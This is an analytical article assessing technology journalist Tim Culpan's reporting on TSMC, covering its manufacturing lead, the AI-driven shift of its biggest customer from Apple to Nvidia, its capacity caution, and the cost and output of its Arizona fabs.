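# Tim Culpan on TSMC: its lead in chipmaking, its AI business and its factories abroad

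## Who is Tim Culpan, and how does he explain TSMC's lead?

Tim Culpan is a technology journalist in Taipei who has covered chips and electronics for about 25 years. He writes above all about Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia sells for AI. Ghost Island Media, a Taiwanese podcast company that interviewed him around the start of June 2026, says he worked at Bloomberg from 2006 to 2024, the first ten years as a reporter and the rest as a columnist. Since 2024 he has worked for himself, mainly through a newsletter called Culpium, and he co-hosts *Supply Chained*, a podcast from Culpium and Asianometry. In *Introducing "The World's Smallest Superpower"*, he announced a deal with Stanford University Press for a book on how Taiwan became a technology power. In November 2024 he expected it to come out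 in about a year and a half, but in early December 2026 it still seemed to have no publisher's page or publication date.

Culpan marks posts on his newsletter, Culpium, as "Opinion" or "Exclusive", and readers have to check the two kinds differently. The opinion pieces use public facts, so readers can check the figures and judge the reasoning. In *A $65 Billion Unprofitable Monopoly*, from December 2024, for example, he suggested that TSMC could price its American chips to lose a little money, so that regulators would worry less about a monopoly. The exclusives rely on unnamed sources, so readers have to wait for events or company filings to confirm them. For *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, from June 2026, several unnamed sources told him about the price rises. TSMC replied that it does not comment on pricing, from which Culpan inferred "a tacit admission", but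 the company did not confirm the rises. Some posts mix the two kinds, such as *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, from January 2026, which combines claims from unnamed sources with TSMC's published revenue. The revenue figures don't prove those claims.

### What a foundry does

Culpan's fullest explanation of TSMC is in a podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *TSMC and the Geopolitics of the Chip Industry with Tim Culpan* (2024). The machine transcript on Metacast has mistakes, such as giving TSMC's founding year as 1997 instead of 1987, but his argument is still clear.

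TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. In 2024 Culpan counted more than 20 of its factories, called fabs, each with a few thousand workers. Most of them sit at screens outside the clean room, because people bring in dust. A fab processes wafers, 12-inch discs of silicon that each carry many chips. A generation of manufacturing technology is called a node, and a new one arrives roughly every two years. In January 2026 the newest node in volume production was N2, with A16 due later that year and A14 around 2028, though Culpan warns that the names are partly marketing. TSMC usually builds a new fab for a new node and keeps the old one running, so it still sells chips made with technology a decade old or more.

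In a July 2024 Bloomberg Opinion column, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024), Culpan put TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity (the newest node or two) at more than 90%. Taiwan had less than a quarter of the whole semiconductor market, behind the US.

A finished wafer still has to be tested, sliced into chips and packaged. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely into one unit. Culpan describes TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method, which puts a graphics processor right beside its memory. He compares it to having the warehouse next door to the shop instead of ten miles down the highway.

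Culpan relies most on the word "recipe", meaning the settings for each step in making a chip. The Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer. Other chipmakers can buy them too, but the machines don't come with instructions for making a particular chip. In a conversation, Culpan gave round numbers of 30 or 40 steps, each with 50 to 100 settings, such as temperature, humidity, air pressure and timing in milliseconds. That makes about 1,500 to 4,000 settings in total. Engineers with advanced degrees work out the recipe, then hand it to operations teams who have to follow it day and night.

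TSMC therefore guards the recipes. Culpan says its printer paper contains metal filaments that set off a detector at the exit, and that the company can wipe the settings if someone seizes a fab. Hardly anyone at TSMC could reveal the whole process, since an engineer who knows one tool thoroughly may have no idea how to run the next one in the line.

### His reasons for the lead

Culpan insists that TSMC's lead was not inevitable. When Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded the company in 1987, Intel, AMD and IBM were already big chipmakers. But TSMC had a rule that it would never compete with its own customers. The rule seemed minor at the time, but it now allows TSMC to make chips for Apple, AMD, Qualcomm, Nvidia and even Intel.

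Apple's history supports his explanation. Samsung made the processors for the first iPhones and then began selling its own smartphones. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how this led Apple to look for a manufacturer that wasn't also a rival.

But neutrality can't be the whole explanation, because customers also need a supplier that can make chips well. Globalfoundries, which took over AMD's factories, also makes chips for other companies, but by Culpan's own account it wasn't very good at it.

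TSMC may also relax the rule. In *AI: TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory*, Parekh (2026) cites a November report by The Information that TSMC is drawing up plans for an advanced memory chip at the request of Nvidia, a customer. The chip would compete with those of SK Hynix, a partner that is building TSMC's technology into its own newest memory and whose head of engineering gave the keynote at a TSMC symposium in April 2026. TSMC is only considering the move.

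Culpan's next reason is that each node builds on the one before. Engineers need to know how they ran the equipment last time to run it this time. "You can't really just start halfway through," he says. A company that falls behind has to learn the old node while the leader works on the next. This is also why he thinks a competitor can't catch up by copying a chip. By the time it has worked out the process, everyone else has moved on. In 2024 he judged that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had got to where TSMC was six or seven years earlier, which he called a pretty good feat but still not good enough.

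This seems right about why catching up is hard, but it doesn't fully explain who leads, because in 1987 other companies had the accumulated knowledge and TSMC overtook them anyway. TSMC has also slipped and recovered. Kundojjala and colleagues report that in 2015 Samsung won more than 60% of Apple's orders for the 14-nanometre generation, after TSMC had built capacity specially for Apple. TSMC's managers were shocked and sped up work on the next node, and from 2016 TSMC was the only maker of Apple's processors. So a slip does serious damage, but a company can recover if it has enough money and a customer willing to come back.

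Culpan also attributes TSMC's lead to hard work. Nearly all fabs run 24 hours a day, he says, but TSMC's research does too, with engineers at their desks at 3 a.m. trying to get the next recipe right. Kundojjala and colleagues mention a "Night Hawk" team that worked around the clock on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that are usable. An opinion writer in the Taipei Times (2026) also puts continuous improvement ahead of acquired technology, and argues that one percentage point of yield can be worth a great deal.

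Culpan says low Taiwanese wages don't explain TSMC's lead, because its biggest cost is equipment, which is out of date within about five years. His later figures support this. In January 2026 he put depreciation, the yearly charge for that equipment, at 45% of TSMC's cost of revenue in 2024, compared with 10% at Google's parent, Alphabet. But he also says that engineers are cheaper in Taiwan than in the US, and that Taiwanese bosses keep their teams understaffed. Those conditions make it easier to staff a research lab through the night. Labour may therefore matter more to TSMC's research than to its manufacturing, and his argument about equipment only covers manufacturing.

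TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gives a similar explanation. *TSMC chair says CoPoS could scale within years* (Chen, 2026) reports that he told shareholders in June that the company's long-term edge rests on technology, manufacturing efficiency and customer trust. This gives Culpan some support, but it isn't independent, since a company's chairman would say this whether or not it was true.

### The letter to President Trump

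Donald Trump explains TSMC's lead differently: he says Taiwan took the industry from the United States. In a July 2024 CNN analysis, *Trump says Taiwan stole America's chip industry. But that's not true*, Chang traces the claim to 2023. Trump repeated it in May 2026, just after a summit in Beijing, and Culpan responded in Culpium with *Dear President Trump, We Didn't Steal Your Chip Business*.

Culpan wrote the letter as satire in the voice of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and says so at the bottom. The fictional Lai jokes about his own independence speeches and angles for an arms sale, but those lines are not evidence of Culpan's politics. The letter's account of chip history can be taken as his own view, because he has made much the same case under his own name in the 2024 column and the Ghost Island Media interview.

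The story begins in 1976, when Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute paid the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) $3.5 million to teach its engineers how to make chips. The letter calls this a huge sum for a country with a gross national product of $1,143 per person, but it equals only what about 3,000 people produced in a year. The existence of a contract with a price matters more than the amount. A Philadelphia Inquirer opinion piece (2026) adds that the technology was not new at the time and was only a minor concern at RCA.

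That same year, according to the letter, Morris Chang suggested to his bosses at Texas Instruments that they make chips for outside clients, but they weren't interested. A decade later he started TSMC in Taiwan to do that. He asked Texas Instruments and Intel to invest, and both said no. According to the 2024 column, Intel did become one of TSMC's earliest customers.

In 1997, Nvidia was a young company with hardly any money and no reliable manufacturer. Its founder, Jensen Huang, wrote to TSMC. Chang telephoned him, then met him and promised that TSMC's staff would "jump through hoops" for Nvidia. Huang has said more than once that Nvidia wouldn't exist without TSMC. Nvidia now competes with Apple to be TSMC's largest customer.

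AMD came to TSMC indirectly. It lost too much money on its own factories and sold them to investors from the United Arab Emirates, who named the business Globalfoundries and got a promise that AMD would have its best chips made there. The results were so poor that AMD paid Globalfoundries for the right to go elsewhere. When the exclusive deal ran out in 2019, AMD went to TSMC. Culpan's figures for AMD's growth after that are imprecise. In the letter he says revenue quadrupled within four years, and in the interview, about a week later, he says three. He gives TSMC the credit ("TSMC saved AMD"), but AMD had also brought out a new processor design, called Zen, and he doesn't try to separate the effects of the two.

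The history is a convincing answer to Trump's use of the word "stole". Taiwan paid for the technology it started with, and American companies turned down the foundry business when Chang offered it to them. Trump also says "took", which is harder to dispute because most advanced chips are now made in Taiwan. Culpan replies that in return the US got chip designers that could grow without building factories. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes the same point and puts the American share of global chip revenue at over 50%.

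In the interview Culpan goes further and says that Taiwan saved the US chip industry. This is much harder to establish, because it depends on whether Nvidia and Qualcomm would have found another manufacturer. By his own account, at least one other Taiwanese company, United Microelectronics (UMC), was making chips to order in the 1990s.

### What the explanation leaves out

Culpan hardly mentions the Taiwanese state among his reasons for TSMC's lead, although it appears throughout the history he tells. A Taiwanese institute bought the RCA licence, and he mentions in passing that TSMC began through the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that Taipei recruited Chang to build up the industry. TSMC would probably not exist without the state, but the state's role does less to explain why the company is ahead now. UMC came out of the same RCA programme, yet TSMC has over 90% of leading-edge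 chipmaking.

Apple's money is the more serious omission. In 2013 Chang committed about $10 billion to build capacity for a single customer. "I bet the company, but I didn't think I would lose," he said later. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple's yearly spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, and that from the 20-nanometre node onward Apple usually took more than half of each new node at launch. Early orders like these let a foundry run wafer after wafer, find out what goes wrong and raise its yield while the customer pays. TSMC's capital spending averaged $2.4 billion a year from 2005 to 2009 and about $24.5 billion a year from 2019 to 2022.

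Culpan knows this but doesn't list it as a cause. In the letter, Chang builds a factory for Apple in record time, and in January 2026 Culpan wrote that Apple had driven TSMC's spending for most of a decade. Adding Apple to the list makes his other reasons fit together better, because neutrality helped to bring Apple in, Apple's orders paid for each new node, and TSMC learned from each node how to make the next.

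Intel could have had Apple as a customer, but its chief executive at the time, Paul Otellini, turned Apple down because he thought the volume wouldn't justify the low margin. Kundojjala and colleagues believe that without Apple's revenue TSMC would probably have come nowhere near its present dominance, though nobody can test this directly. Intel may now get a second chance. In May 2026 MacDailyNews reported a preliminary agreement for Intel to make some of Apple's chips. If Culpan is right about accumulated knowledge, Intel should make slow progress. The SemiAnalysis team, writing four months before the agreement, guessed that Apple might start with its basic Mac processors and that at least 70% of those chips would be usable if made on Intel's process. They put the figure above 80% for a chip of about that size on TSMC's N3.

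## What does he say the AI boom has done to TSMC?

Culpan thinks the AI boom has made TSMC much richer and changed which customer matters most to it. Apple used to dominate TSMC's customer list, but in January 2026 he reported in Culpium that Apple now has to compete with Nvidia for capacity. He says this is because AI has created huge demand for powerful chips, smartphone sales have levelled off, and each AI processor takes up more of a wafer.

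### Apple and Nvidia

Unnamed sources told Culpan that C.C. Wei visited Apple's headquarters in August 2025 and announced the largest price rise in years. They also said that Apple's designs no longer had a guaranteed place in TSMC's fabs, and that Nvidia had probably been TSMC's top customer in at least one or two quarters of 2025. When Culpan asked about the ranking, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said, "We don't discuss that."

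The public figures in the report are correct. TSMC's revenue rose 36% in 2025 to $122 billion, and its gross margin reached 62.3% in the fourth quarter, even though its overseas fabs lowered it. Its fourth-quarter report, TSMC (2026), shows revenue from high-performance computing up 48% and from smartphones up 11%. Manufacturing Dive reports that high-performance computing rose from 51% of revenue in 2024 to 58% in 2025, while smartphones fell from 35% to 29%. The high-performance computing category is broader than AI, because TSMC also counts PCs, tablets and game consoles in it. Culpan points out that it includes Apple's Mac processors too.

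Readers can now check the ranking in TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*, which list two unnamed customers that each brought in more than 10% of revenue. Customer A paid NT$727 billion, or 19% of the total, about double the NT$352 billion it paid in 2024. Customer B's payments rose only 3%, to NT$645 billion, or 17% of the total. TSMC seems to assign the letters by rank, because its 2024 annual report used "Customer A" for the company that is now Customer B.

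In February Culpan identified Customer A as Nvidia, at $23.3 billion, and Customer B as Apple, at $20.7 billion. The names are his inference, but a good one, because Customer A's purchases doubled in a year, which fits Nvidia far better than Apple. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia reportedly overtook Apple to become TSMC's biggest customer in 2025* also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company took first place. So Culpan's sources were right, and he was if anything too careful in January, when he said only that Nvidia might have passed Apple over the full year. The accounts also suggest that SemiAnalysis's estimate of Apple's 2025 spending, $24 billion, was about $3 billion too high.

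The price talk in Cupertino is harder to check, and neither Apple nor TSMC has confirmed what Wei said there. Culpan treats TSMC's rising gross margin as evidence of its pricing power, but a margin can rise for other reasons. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wendell Huang says the margin rose to 67.7% that quarter mainly because of lower costs and fuller fabs. Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time…'*, reports that Wei promised shareholders in June to keep prices stable. That same month, Culpan's sources told him about price rises on every advanced node. At least one of these accounts must be incomplete.

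SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* gives some support to the claim that Apple has to fight for wafers. It estimates that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, which would leave almost no room for phone and PC processors. But Apple may be leaving N3 partly by choice, since it was the first customer for N2.

TSMC's phone business hasn't shrunk in dollars, though. Smartphones brought in 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $9.8 billion, compared with an average of about $8.9 billion a quarter in 2025. Over the same period, high-performance computing grew from about $17.7 billion a quarter to $31.8 billion. Apple could be getting fewer wafers than it wants, or it may not want many more. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC expected a weaker phone market in 2026 because memory chips were scarce and expensive, and that would limit Apple's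 orders regardless of how much Nvidia ordered.

### Why he still rates Apple as the steadier customer

Culpan expects Apple to remain important to TSMC for at least another decade, because it buys so many kinds of chip. At least a dozen TSMC fabs make chips for Apple, including processors for phones and Macs and custom chips for accessories. Nvidia buys a huge number of wafers, but mostly at or near the leading edge. He calls Nvidia's business "a bit niche", though he admits that the niche is currently the hottest product on the planet.

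TSMC keeps its old fabs running, so it needs customers for older technology as well as current technology. A customer that buys from a dozen fabs helps to fill them. If AI demand dropped, the newest and most expensive fabs would lose the most orders.

He also thinks TSMC's technology will come to suit Apple better again. A16 delivers power through the back of the chip, which Wei says is best for high-performance computing, while A14 is designed for both phones and data centres. So Culpan expects Apple to have a hard year or two and then an easier time.

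The second half of that forecast looks less certain now. On the July call, Wei said that both phone and AI customers were strongly interested in A14. TSMC has also announced A12, a version that delivers power through the back of the chip and should enter volume production in 2029. Apple may get a node that suits it in 2028 but still have to compete with Nvidia for capacity. The AI boom also affects the old fabs more than Culpan's account implies. TSMC is converting N5 equipment to make N3 chips and shifting work among N7, N5 and N3, so AI orders can fill some of the older capacity. Culpan did mention such conversions in a footnote, as an exception.

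### Is TSMC building too slowly?

In the same post Culpan defends TSMC against the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who had described it as "unwilling/unable to expand capacity fast enough to meet Nvidia's book". Evans cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in 2024 that investing too little in AI was a much bigger risk than investing too much. Culpan calls the complaint "wrong, and unfair". Pichai's rule may be sensible for Google, he argues, but TSMC has a different kind of business. He uses figures for 2024 to show it:

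| Company | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | Depreciation as a share of cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | over 33% | 45% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 15% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 2.5% | 5.7% |

The depreciation column is the important one, because depreciation doesn't fall when customers stop ordering. Nvidia owns no fabs, so its main risk is unsold stock. Culpan calculates that Nvidia could have written off its entire inventory in October 2025 and still had a gross margin close to TSMC's.

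TSMC's position is made worse by having to commit money long before its customers do. A fab takes two to three years to build, and Wei told investors in January that the $52–56 billion budget for 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. The spending was really for 2028 and 2029. According to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, customers pay to lock in their production slots about six months before manufacturing starts. If demand disappears while a fab is going up, TSMC is "left holding the baby", as Culpan puts it. Wei said he was "also very nervous" about the budget.

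For a rough estimate of how a downturn would affect TSMC, suppose a company has sales of $100 and production costs of $40, close to TSMC's recent margin. If depreciation makes up the same share of costs as at TSMC, $18 of the $40 is fixed. If sales fall by a third and all other costs fall in proportion, the gross margin drops from 60% to about 51%. With Alphabet's share of depreciation, it drops only to 58%. So Culpan is right that TSMC would suffer more, but a 51% gross margin is hardly a disaster. It would take falling prices or a much deeper slump to cause one. The estimate slightly understates the drop for TSMC, because wages don't fall in step with sales and its depreciation will grow as the new fabs open.

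In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published later in January, Ben Thompson made a stronger case than Evans. TSMC's capital expenditure rose sharply in 2021, then stayed roughly flat and even fell in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT's release had set off a rush of spending by the big cloud companies. Since fabs take years to build, Thompson blames those flat years for today's shortage. He calls TSMC a brake on the AI build-out. Wei had said in January that cloud companies told him TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck, and that they had arranged their power supplies years before.

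Thompson calls TSMC's caution "extremely rational", for much the same reasons as Culpan. But he argues that the risk hasn't gone away, because the cloud companies lose sales when TSMC builds too little. Those losses are easy to miss because nobody goes bankrupt from them. Begging TSMC to build more won't help, because it has already declined to take that risk. Only the fear of losing business would change its behaviour, so Thompson wants the cloud companies and chip designers to help Samsung or Intel become real competitors.

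Culpan's figures therefore explain why TSMC is careful with its own money, which is enough to answer Evans. Thompson's argument is still unanswered, because caution that makes sense for TSMC's shareholders can leave everyone downstream without enough chips.

### What happened during 2026

Culpan's own reporting soon partly supported Thompson. In late February his sources told him that TSMC was urging customers to apply for N2 production as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027, and that large blocks of capacity were nearly sold out for two years. N2 had entered volume production only in the previous six months. Equity analysts had already said N3 was sold out well into 2027. Chip designers had to decide up to a year before delivery, because manufacturing and packaging added four to six months to the lead time set by the payment deadline. Customers could still ask for rush orders, at a large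 premium and with no guarantee.

PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028* passed on a similar claim from the South Korean newspaper Chosun in March. TSMC hasn't confirmed the booking dates, but it has confirmed the shortage. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes Wei in June: "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." In July Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported that Nvidia and others were still short of chips and that orders were spilling over to other foundries and packaging firms. This created a little of the competition Thompson wanted, though it came from a lack of capacity at TSMC rather than any plan by its customers.

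TSMC responded in July by raising its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It also raised its forecast for revenue growth from nearly 30% to slightly above 40%. Wendell Huang said that spending over the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than over the past three.

The budget's share of revenue, the ratio Culpan himself uses, has barely moved, even though the new budget looks like a change of heart. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion and a forecast of $52.3–54.3 billion for the fourth. Together with the first half, that makes about $176 billion for the year. The midpoint of the new budget is then about 35% of revenue, compared with about 34% on the January plan and just over 33% in 2024. TSMC is spending more mainly because it is earning more, and it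 isn't taking a bigger gamble relative to its size.

TSMC also seems to have misjudged demand recently. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, describes a September talk by Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice president. By July, TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would need for 2026 was about 1.9 times the figure from the end of 2025. Hou said suppliers weren't ready for this. If so, TSMC could have expanded only so fast in 2026 even with a bigger budget, although it had told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans.

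Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports Wei as saying in October 2026 that supply still fell far short of demand, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests. TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction and expected to double its yearly N2 output in 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports record profit, though rising N2 shipments lowered TSMC's gross margin slightly, to 66.4%.

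So far, Thompson has been more right than Culpan about the consequences. TSMC could have sold more chips in 2026 if it had built more fabs in 2023 and 2024, and its caution has hurt its customers. That doesn't settle whether TSMC should have known this at the time, and Culpan's argument is about a downturn that hasn't come. But his defence of TSMC gets weaker as its margins rise. TSMC now keeps about two thirds of its revenue after production costs, so it can afford more empty factory space than it could in 2024.

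### His doubts about AI spending

Culpan sympathizes with TSMC because he believes that "the AI boom won't last forever," as he wrote in January. He thought the bubble might burst or slowly deflate, but he was sure that growth would flatten and that demand for leading-edge AI chips would then fall.

The last step doesn't follow, because demand can stop growing and stay level at a very high point. TSMC would then have too many fabs, since it builds them for growth, but that is a milder problem than a collapse. Culpan also gives no date, so nothing that happened in 2026 can prove him wrong, though the year's events did go against him. TSMC raised its forecasts, and Wei described a new source of demand in AI agents, which need more ordinary processors alongside the AI accelerators.

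Culpan had been more specific a year earlier, in a February 2025 Culpium essay on tariffs, *How a TSMC Tax Would be a FAFO Move for the US*. There he criticised Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years. He called the figure "little more than vaporware" and dared readers to prove him wrong. He doubted the partners would invest $125 billion a year.

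One of his reasons was the record of SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, who had made a similar pledge when Trump first became president. By March 2021 Son's two Vision Funds had invested $81 billion, but much of it went to companies outside the United States. Culpan also expected many of the data centres to be redundant within the four years, because chips improve quickly and new liquid cooling systems might force owners to rebuild whole sites. The internet bubble of the 1990s, by contrast, left behind useful cables.

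Stargate has turned out to be more than vaporware. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported that by September 2025 the partners had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, and that the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at all seven US sites in April 2026 and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

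But only 0.3 gigawatts was operating at that point, about 3% of the projected total. (Epoch AI first published 0.6 and corrected it within a week.) We can't tell from plans and building sites how much the partners have spent, so Culpan's narrower forecast, that they wouldn't reach $125 billion a year, is still open. Nobody can judge his prediction about redundant data centres before 2029. Thompson argues that how many of OpenAI's deals are fulfilled depends on how much capacity TSMC builds. If that's right, Stargate could fall short because there are too few chips, rather than too little money as Culpan expected.

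## What did he say the Arizona factories would cost and achieve, and what happened?

TSMC first promised to spend $12 billion on a fab in Phoenix, Arizona. It has raised the figure four times since then:

| Date | Total planned | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
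| July 2026 | $265 billion | Several more fabs and packaging plants |

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the latest plan. TSMC may build more. C.C. Wei said in October that he had sent a team to assess Texas as well, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). But most of this is still only planned, and at the start of December 2026 only the first fab was making chips.

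Culpan has made two main predictions about TSMC's Arizona factories. In 2022 he said they would be too small to make the US independent in chips, and in 2024 he said the most advanced ones would lose money into the 2030s. The first prediction has mostly held up, but the second looks wrong so far.

### The arithmetic of 2022

President Biden went to Phoenix in December 2022 to celebrate the $40 billion plan, which he said could be a game changer. Culpan replied in a Bloomberg column, which TechCentral reprinted, that it wouldn't be one, mainly because the two fabs would be tiny compared with the rest of TSMC.

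TSMC planned to make 600,000 wafers a year in Arizona. The whole company was on track for 15.4 million in 2022, and its capacity had grown by an average of 8.1% a year over the previous five years. If that rate continued, capacity would reach about 21 million wafers in 2026, and Arizona would account for 2.85% of it.

He then estimated how much capacity the US would need. American companies accounted for 64% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and Apple alone for 26%. Culpan put Apple's share of TSMC's capacity lower, at up to 20%, because it buys the newest and most expensive chips. Supplying Apple alone would therefore take about seven times the planned 2.85%. (He wrote "a further seven times", but six more would be enough because the plan already includes the first 2.85%.) He said TSMC would have to spend around $1 trillion to supply every American customer.

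Culpan doesn't show how he got the trillion-dollar figure, but 64% is about 22 times 2.85%, and 22 times $40 billion is about $900 billion. If he had scaled down the 64% as he did Apple's share, his figure would have been closer to $700 billion.

The bigger problem is that the 21 million includes wafers from all of TSMC's older nodes, while the plan for Arizona was only N4 and N3. Arizona's share of leading-edge chips, the kind Biden had come to celebrate, was always going to be larger than 2.85%. The trillion is also too high, because it prices old-technology wafers as if they all had to be made in new N3 fabs. TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) cites a City of Phoenix forecast that Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once TSMC has finished all its announced projects.

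The plan's budget has also grown 6.6-fold since the column, though Culpan had said of a sevenfold expansion, "That's just not going to happen." Wafer output will grow by less, because some of the money is for packaging and research, and fabs for newer nodes cost more. Culpan did foresee some of the expansion. He worked out from the size of the site that it had room for six fabs, and told readers to expect a third, a fourth and maybe a fifth.

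Culpan was too optimistic about timing. He expected the second Arizona fab to start in 2026 and Arizona to run two to three years behind Taiwan. EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) gives a start date of the third quarter of 2027 for that fab, which will make N3 chips. Culpan dated N3's arrival in Taiwan to 2023, so the lag will be about four years. The gap may narrow with later fabs, because TSMC expects to complete new American plants in no more than two years, after taking five to complete the first, according to MacRumors' *'Made in America' Apple Silicon to Lag Behind Taiwan's Output* (2025).

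### What the first fab makes

By September 2024 Culpan was much more impressed. Unnamed sources had told him that the first fab was already making Apple's A16, a 2022 phone processor unrelated to TSMC's A16 node. He had expected Apple to start with a minor chip, like the one in its AirPods earphones. In Culpium's *Apple Mobile Processors Are Now Made in America. By TSMC* he called the choice "hugely significant".

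Culpium's *AMD to Make High-Performance Chips at TSMC Arizona Next Year* (2024) followed a month later. In January 2025, Culpium's *Apple Doubles Down with Second Chip at TSMC Arizona* (2025) added an Apple Watch chip and AMD's Ryzen 9000 PC processor to the list of products. Culpan wrote that Nvidia was "in the queue".

AMD and Nvidia have since confirmed that they use the fab. Reuters' *AMD set to produce its CPU chip at TSMC plant in Arizona* reported in April 2025 that AMD said it was ready to start production there. AMD named a server processor, the fifth-generation EPYC, whereas Culpan's sources said a PC processor was already in production three months earlier. Both product lines use AMD's Zen 5 design, so he and AMD may have been describing the same piece of silicon. Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first American production wafer of Blackwell, Nvidia's AI chip, in October 2025. Culpan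 had expected Nvidia to be a customer by the middle of that year, so his forecast was a little early.

TSMC wouldn't discuss the Apple chips with Culpan. But Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) say in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, a SemiAnalysis study, that Apple phone processors and AMD computing chips made up most of the fab's early output. This supports his reports on both companies, though it doesn't show which Apple models were involved. Culpan was only "99% sure" which Watch chip it was.

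His capacity figures still depend on his sources. In January 2025 they told him that the first half of the fab was running at about 10,000 wafers a month and that the finished fab would reach 24,000. The finished fab would therefore make 288,000 wafers a year, which is less than half of the 600,000 TSMC had planned for two fabs and about 1.4% of the 21 million he had projected for 2026. So even the 2.85% he cited dismissively was probably too high for this year. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) puts capacity at 90,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, but this looks like a mistake because the site has only one working fab.

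Culpan thought the AMD news mattered even more than Apple's, because high-performance chips brought the US closer to making AI hardware entirely at home. He also warned that the wafers would go back to Taiwan for packaging for the foreseeable future. Amkor, an American packaging company, planned to eventually package them in Arizona, but its schedule was vague. He was right. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* reports that Nvidia's wafers also have to go to Taiwan for packaging, and Borecraft reports that Arizona's wafers were still making the trip in May 2026. In July TSMC was only starting preparatory work on its own first packaging plant in Arizona.

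### Why Arizona costs more

In his December 2024 essay on Arizona, Culpan treats the higher costs there as common knowledge and doesn't explain them, but his news reports give some of the reasons. TSMC runs much of its own gas supply in Taiwan but hired an outside company, Linde, in Arizona. Culpan thinks Taiwanese manufacturers are good at running things themselves and struggle when they have to rely on foreign firms abroad.

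Staffing has been hard too. In January 2025, sources told Culpan that TSMC had just invited its Taiwanese employees to apply for a couple of hundred jobs in Arizona, in areas such as fab operations and equipment installation. Local staff already outnumbered the Taiwanese there, and TSMC wanted to hire more locally, so he doubted that it was recruiting from Taiwan willingly.

Patel and colleagues also cite permits, which take about twice as long in the US as in Taiwan, where the government limits how long some of them can take. They report that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no facilities in Arizona yet.

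These problems raise the cost of building a fab much more than the cost of running it. Wendell Huang has said that construction costs four to five times as much in the US as in Taiwan. On an earnings call quoted by the blog Interconnected, he blamed labour, permits and health and safety rules. But TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* estimates that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona. In its model, equipment accounts for well over two thirds of the cost of a wafer and labour for less than 2%. American wages therefore affect TSMC's costs mostly through construction. This fits Culpan's general view that equipment, not labour, dominates TSMC's costs.

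The two estimates are only just compatible. If a building costs four times as much in Arizona, but a wafer costs less than 10% more, then the building can account for only about 3% of the cost of a Taiwanese wafer. That's possible, since a building lasts much longer than the machines inside it. But then expensive chemicals, engineers on loan from Taiwan and accidents could add almost nothing to the cost, so the true gap may well be wider than TechInsights estimates.

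### The unprofitable monopoly

*A $65 Billion Unprofitable Monopoly*, the December 2024 essay, connects these costs to competition law. Culpan's argument goes as follows.

TSMC is so dominant that regulators might treat it as a monopoly. In 2024 it adopted a new definition of its market, called "Foundry 2.0". The old definition covered only foundries, a market worth $115 billion in 2023, of which TSMC had about 61%. The new one adds packaging, testing, the making of masks (the stencils for printing chips) and companies like Intel that make their own chips, but excludes memory. That market was worth $250 billion, and TSMC's share was 28%. TSMC's sales are about $70 billion under either definition, so its share is lower only because the new one counts more of the industry.

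Regulators also look at pricing power, so TSMC's gross margin of over 53% was a problem. Culpan suggests the Arizona factories could help by losing money. TSMC had said it would charge more for chips made in America. If the increase covered most of the extra cost but not all of it, TSMC could point to a dominant American business that made no profit.

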